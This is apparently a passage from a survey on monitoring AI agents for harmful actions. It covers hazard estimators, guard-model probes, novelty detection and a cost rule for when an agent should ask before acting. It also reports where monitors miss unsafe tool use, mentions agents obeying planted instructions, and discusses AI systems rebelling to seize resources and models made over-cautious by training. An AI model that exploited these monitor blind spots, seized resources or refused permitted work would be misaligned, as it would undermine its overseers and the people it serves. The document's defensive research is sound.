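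To find out whether a gate works for its own agent, a company has to review some familiar steps as well as novel ones. If it reviews only the steps the gate flags, it will learn how often novel steps are dangerous but not whether familiar steps are safer.

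## Estimating harm directly, with novelty as one input

Before deleting the folder "archive_old", a careful administrator would want to know what it contains and whether there is a backup. How often anyone has run a similar command matters much less. A hazard estimate similarly uses what an action does to predict how likely it is to cause harm, without considering how unfamiliar the action is. Researchers have built such estimates for language-model agents by having a model judge a general description of the action, by predicting its consequences, and by training a classifier on a model's internal states.

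### Describing the action in general terms

Language models often recognize a kind of action as dangerous in a general description but miss it in a transcript. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this with 328 simulated agent runs that contained risky actions. They turned each run into a general description, such as an agent deleting files from a nearly full disk without checking whether they were important. On average, nine models classified the described action as risky 99.3% of the time, but did so only 78.2% of the time when shown the actual transcript. (The paper's summary gives the drop as more than 23%, but these rates differ by about 21 points.) When the models had to continue the task from just before the risky action, only 13.3% of their continuations were completely safe.

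Tang and colleagues used this gap to build a check that runs before each action. One copy of the agent's model restates the situation in general terms, and another copy, the verifier, uses that description to judge the proposed action. If the verifier finds a risk, it returns a criticism and the agent proposes a different action. In one test, an agent was about to share financial data. The verifier flagged the date range when it lacked the general description, but when it had the description, it flagged that the agent was sending sensitive information without the user's consent.

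Across eight models, the average share of completely safe continuations rose by 55.3 percentage points, from 14% to 69%. Safety guidelines in the agent's prompt raised it to about 45% without a verifier, so more than half of the gain came without one. Another language model scored the continuations for safety.

A general description has an advantage over an embedding because it can mention something that didn't happen, such as a check for a backup. It also removes most of the wording that makes harmless sessions look different from one another. But it helps only if the model writing it includes the right details. The description "The agent deletes an old folder", for example, would leave out the danger. In the test where models did almost perfectly, the program that wrote the descriptions had a list of risky patterns to look for, which probably made the models' task easier.

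Every run in these tests was risky, so the tests don't provide a false-alarm rate, and a model that always answered yes would have scored 100% on both the descriptions and the transcripts. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and current ones may recognize far more of the risks. But among the models tested, the gap between recognizing a risk and avoiding it was about as large for the more capable models as for the less capable ones.

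### Predicting what the action leads to

Some harm becomes visible only over several steps. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to the folder. Each step looks routine, but together they expose a confidential document.

DreamGuard is a world model for agents that use tools. It keeps a compact summary of the run so far, combines it with the proposed action and predicts the next state as a list of numbers. It calculates two scores from that prediction, one for the chance that the action causes immediate harm and one for the risk building up over the run.

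The second score needs training labels for steps that come before the harm. Lin and colleagues label the harmful step 1 and let the labels of earlier steps shrink with distance from it. With a decay constant of 2, for example, the labels one, two and three steps before the harm are 1, 0.61 and 0.37. During a run, DreamGuard smooths this score in two ways, with a long-running average and an average over recent steps. It then combines both averages with the immediate score so that any one of them can raise the total. Leaving out the weights, an immediate score of 0.1 and averages of 0.3 and 0.4 give

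1 − (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.62

DreamGuard might therefore stop the agent from creating the public link even though the immediate score is low. It sets this threshold from the highest combined score in each safe calibration run, which accounts for the dependence between steps.

On SafetyDrift, the benchmark that supplied its training data, DreamGuard flagged 96.3% of new unsafe runs and 3.7% of safe ones. When it intervened before the first harmful action, it did so 3.6 steps ahead on average. The sample was probably small, because every detection and false-alarm rate reported for this benchmark is a multiple of 1/27.

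Lin and colleagues then applied the same thresholds to other benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which tests whether agents obey instructions planted in the data they read, DreamGuard flagged 76.9% of unsafe runs and 29.4% of safe ones. Thresholds calibrated on safe runs from one source did not control false alarms on another, so they suggest recalibrating with data from the new setting.

Unlike a detector based on surprise, DreamGuard learns from examples labelled as harmful. It could in principle learn that deleting a production database is dangerous even if the server returns an ordinary "done" message. But it needs examples of that kind of harm, and the transcript must show which database the command will reach.

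### Reading harm from a model's internal states

A guard model is a language model trained to label text safe or unsafe. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) tested whether such models detect unsafe tool use by an agent when no message in the run looks harmful. They used 180 pairs of runs. The two runs in each pair differed only in a tool's schema, the text that describes the tool's inputs to the agent.

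In one pair, an agent logs in to a user's Twitter account. The safe version of the schema names the two inputs "username" and "password" and describes them. The unsafe version calls them "u" and "p" with no description, without indicating which one is secret. All eight messages, the other 31 schemas and the agent's final action are identical, so a novelty gate would probably give both runs almost the same score.

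The outputs of three guard models ranked the unsafe run above the safe one no more often than chance, but the models' internal states did differ between the two. Jiao and Anderson averaged this difference over some of the pairs and used the resulting direction to rank the rest. This ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly in the guard models and 98% in ordinary language models. As a control, they made the same edit to a tool the agent never called. The direction then ranked the edited run higher only 54% of the time, so it wasn't just detecting a damaged schema. However, nobody reran the agents to see whether the vague schemas caused harm.

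The direction for unsafe tool use was nearly perpendicular to the one for openly harmful content. A detector trained only on abusive or criminal text may therefore miss an agent that misuses its tools.

Jiao and Anderson built a detector, TACIT, that reads both kinds of harm from a general-purpose language model as it processes the run. Its simplest version is a linear probe. The probe takes the model's internal state *x*, multiplies each number in it by a learned weight, adds a constant *c*, and converts the sum *z* = *w* · *x* + *c* to an estimated probability of harm:

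1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The refined versions combine several probes or several layers of the model. The next table gives the average macro-F1 over six benchmarks. Macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe runs, and random guessing scores about 50% when the two classes are equally common.

| Detector | TACIT trained on part of every benchmark | TACIT tested on a benchmark left out of training |
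|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, the best guard model | 62.3% | 61.1% |
| Linear probe | 80.7% | 62.6% |
| Best refined version | 86.2% | 65.7% |

AgentDoG was the same model in both columns, and its score changed only because the second test used more runs. The probe's lead over AgentDoG shrank from 18.4 points to 1.5. The probe fell to 58.3%, below AgentDoG, when Llama-3.1-8B replaced Qwen3-4B.

The probe's score fell most on TraceSafe, the benchmark that supplied the schema pairs, from 77.5% to 41.7%. In 630 of TraceSafe's 1,080 unsafe runs, the action doesn't fit the interface of the tool it calls. The other benchmarks rarely label that kind of harm, so a probe trained on them had few examples to learn from. Some of the fall may also come from a badly placed threshold.

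Some probes do transfer well. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a mean AUROC above 0.91 on new kinds of real-world data, using probes trained only on synthetic examples. Those probes detect whether a conversation has high stakes, which may be easier to recognize across subjects than whether a particular tool call is safe.

### When the estimate deserves less trust

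A company usually can't tell from a hazard estimate alone whether the current run resembles the data the probe was trained on. The probe returns a probability for a TraceSafe run even if it was never trained on such runs. Novelty can serve as a warning that the estimate may be wrong.

Recognizing when a harm estimator is outside its training data is easier than detecting harm. A distance score would probably rate every TraceSafe run, safe or unsafe, as unfamiliar to a probe trained on the other five benchmarks. The score would then be useless for separating safe runs from unsafe ones, but it would correctly indicate that the probe is working outside its training data. This task also needs a different reference set, which should contain all the runs used to train the estimator, including harmful ones, because an estimator trained on many accidental deletions may judge another one well.

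Jiao and Anderson didn't test whether distance predicts the probe's mistakes. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Guard models trained on some kinds of unsafe conversation often missed other kinds. Adding an OOD detector significantly raised the share they caught, and a small guard model with a detector outperformed a guard model 20 times as large without one. But extra alarms will almost always catch more failures, so a company also needs to know how many safe conversations the combination flags.

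Guérin and colleagues' distinction between novelty and error in image classifiers also applies to the hazard estimator. They simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known labels to reject every unfamiliar image and accept every familiar one. When the unfamiliar images showed objects the classifier had no category for, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most tests, because the classifier made those errors on familiar images. The detector missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered or attacked versions of familiar ones.

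They also compared six real monitors in 54 settings, and the monitors ranked differently depending on whether they were judged on detecting unfamiliar images or the classifier's errors. A company should therefore choose a novelty score by how well it predicts the hazard estimator's mistakes. It can hold back some labelled runs, sort them by novelty and check whether the estimator is wrong more often on the unfamiliar ones.

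Such a check should be compared with simple baselines. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) measures how far an agent's internal states stray from those in successful runs, to find failures that produce no error message. In its test data, the faulty step tends to come near the end of a run, so a rule that uses only a step's position can also do well.

Recent work on monitoring likewise treats novelty as one signal among several. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) calls a yes-or-no novelty signal insufficient on its own, so its framework passes the signal to a second layer that helps decide what to do. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns landing aircraft by camera, discusses out-of-distribution monitoring as one type of runtime monitoring.

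### A rule for when to ask

A company can combine the estimate and the novelty score by letting novelty determine how uncertain the estimate is. The earlier formula for when an interruption pays off can then use a cautious upper bound *u* in place of the probability of harm. With *H* and *c* again as the costs of the harm and of asking, and assuming that asking always prevents the harm, the agent proceeds when

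*u* × *H* < *c*

Suppose asking costs 5 and the harm would cost 100. The agent then asks whenever the upper bound is 0.05 or more.

| Action | Estimated probability of harm | Upper bound | Cost of harm | Largest expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cleanup | 0.01 | 0.02 | 100 | 2 | Proceed |
| Novel deletion | 0.01 | 0.20 | 100 | 20 | Ask |
| Novel but reversible change | 0.01 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.4 | Proceed |
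| Familiar but dangerous deletion | 0.30 | 0.35 | 100 | 35 | Ask |

The first three actions have the same estimate. The agent asks about the novel deletion because the estimate could be far too low and the harm would be severe. It makes the reversible change without asking because the harm, even if it were certain, would be less disruptive than the question. A novelty gate would have stopped that change and allowed the dangerous but familiar deletion.

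*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* likewise argues that a model should answer more freely when a mistake would do little damage. Reversibility is useful in this rule because it lowers *H*, but it seems less useful for detecting novelty. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that comparing how likely a change is in the forward and reverse directions gave no additional advantage in detecting unusual conditions.

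If the reviewer blocks only 13.6% of dangerous actions, as in Anthropic's test, asking about the novel deletion saves at most 0.20 × 0.136 × 100 = 2.72, which is less than the cost of asking. Deleting the folder without asking would still be a poor choice. The company would do better to reduce the harm a mistaken deletion would cause, for example by having the agent rename the folder and wait a month before deleting it.

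### Where the upper bound comes from

The rule depends on *u*, and there is no fully satisfactory way to get it. The most transparent method is to count harmless actions. If *n* independent, similar actions have all been harmless, a 95% upper bound on the probability of harm is about 3/*n*. Fourteen harmless deletions give a bound of about 0.19, and it takes 59 to get below 0.05. If the loss from harm were 50,000 instead of 100, the agent would need about 30,000 harmless examples before it could stop asking. With no examples the bound is 1, so the agent asks unless the loss from harm would be smaller than the loss from asking.

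Counting also raises the problem of distance again, because someone has to decide which past deletions are similar enough to count. If the agent counts 59 staging deletions as evidence about a production deletion, the bound will be far too low.

Another option is to train several hazard estimators and use the highest estimate, or an average of the highest few. For an unfamiliar command, five estimators might return 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20, and the agent would use 0.20 as the upper bound. This method responds to novelty without explicitly measuring distance, as long as the estimators disagree about unfamiliar cases. Estimators trained on the same data may all make the same mistake.

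Statistical guarantees usually cover a set of cases as a whole. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that selects prompts by a proven upper bound on risk measures such as the average loss once the prompt is in use. A low average loss still allows a few very dangerous actions. Conformal thresholds such as DreamGuard's don't solve this problem, because they limit only false alarms.

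Even a good method for widening the bound in unfamiliar cases won't correct a confident mistake about a familiar one. Suppose the server agent has safely deleted hundreds of old folders, all of which had backups. The estimators agree on 0.01 for "archive_old", the novelty score is low and the bound stays at 0.02. If "archive_old" has no backup and the transcript doesn't mention that, the agent deletes the only copy without asking. Checking for a backup before every deletion would prevent this, and the check works the same way for familiar and unfamiliar folders.

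### Training an agent to be cautious

The rule described so far is outside the agent. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) trained a system that asks for help in new situations without a designer specifying when. In their simplest task, the system sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 for naming it correctly and 0 otherwise. It can also choose an eleventh action, which always earns 0.25. Mohammedalamen and colleagues call this action asking for help, but the system has only a number for it.

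The system uses many neural networks trained to predict the reward for each action. Their predictions are similar for digits but often differ for a picture of a shoe, because nothing in training determined what they should predict for it. The system repeatedly samples *N* of these networks, averages the *k* lowest predictions and adjusts its policy to do well under that pessimistic average.

In an invented example with *k* = 1, three networks predict rewards of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.0 for calling the shoe a 7. The pessimistic value is 0.0, so asking for help, which earns 0.25, is better. For a clear 7, the networks might predict 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, so the system names the digit.

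The most cautious version used the lowest of 20 predictions. When it chose a policy for each image separately, it asked for help on 89% of clothing pictures and 68% of letters. It asked less than 2% of the time on familiar digits. It asked much less often when it had to find one policy for a whole collection, at 29% for clothing and at most 6% for letters.

Most of the letters it didn't ask about, such as *o*, *s* and *z*, look like digits. The networks presumably agreed on these letters because the letters resembled the training images, so this system also fails when something new looks familiar.

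The system also needed enough data to learn caution. With only 1% of the training images and some noise in the rewards, it didn't become more cautious, because the networks hadn't learned that the eleventh action reliably gives a reward. In another task, help was sometimes unavailable, and choosing it then brought a penalty. In those cases, the cautious versions never chose help and switched to labels with a smaller penalty for being wrong.

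Mohammedalamen and colleagues also tested a simple driving game in which obstacles appeared only beside the road during training. When obstacles later appeared on the road, the cautious versions drove more slowly and hit fewer of them. These are small, simulated tasks, and the method assumes that the effects of actions are known and only the rewards are uncertain. For a server agent, the effects of a command are often uncertain too.

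Language models can also learn a general attitude to risk. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) examines risk aversion as a safeguard against AI systems with bad goals. A risk-averse system should prefer a modest, likely payment for cooperating with people over a small chance of gaining enormous resources by rebelling. Developers can safely train this preference only on small gambles, so it has to carry over to very large ones.

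Before training, Qwen3-8B chose the cooperative option in about 2% of the gambles with astronomical stakes. Training on small gambles raised this to about 70% with the best methods. That is a large effect across 98 orders of magnitude, but Zhang and colleagues say it isn't consistent enough for a reliable safeguard.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead trained models to match a written description of a risk-averse character. They wanted a specific degree of caution, which they defined by the utility function

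*U(x)* = −e^(−0.01*x*)

where *x* is an amount in dollars. An agent with this utility prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100, but prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a certain $5.

When Dhoot and colleagues changed how they presented the choices, for example by asking for a tool call instead of an answer, the best of these models chose the right option 90% of the time for one size of Qwen and 95% for another. Models trained directly on example gambles did so 46% to 57% of the time. With Gemma models, training on the examples worked at least as well as training on the character description. As a side effect, the training made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every question designed to test the exact degree of risk aversion.

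Too much caution also causes problems outside such tests. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse, including in economic forecasts where some risk-taking is valuable. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* partly addresses this with a single model whose sensitivity to risk users can adjust for each task.

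Risk aversion changes how an agent weighs the probability of harm, but it doesn't make the agent's estimate of that probability more accurate. The prompt states the odds in the gambles that Zhang and colleagues used, but an agent working on a server has to estimate them. With Dhoot and colleagues' utility function, a 1% chance of losing $500 is as bad as a certain loss of about $91, so the agent would pay $5 to ask. If it wrongly estimates the chance at 0.01%, the equivalent loss is about $1.50, and it goes ahead without asking.
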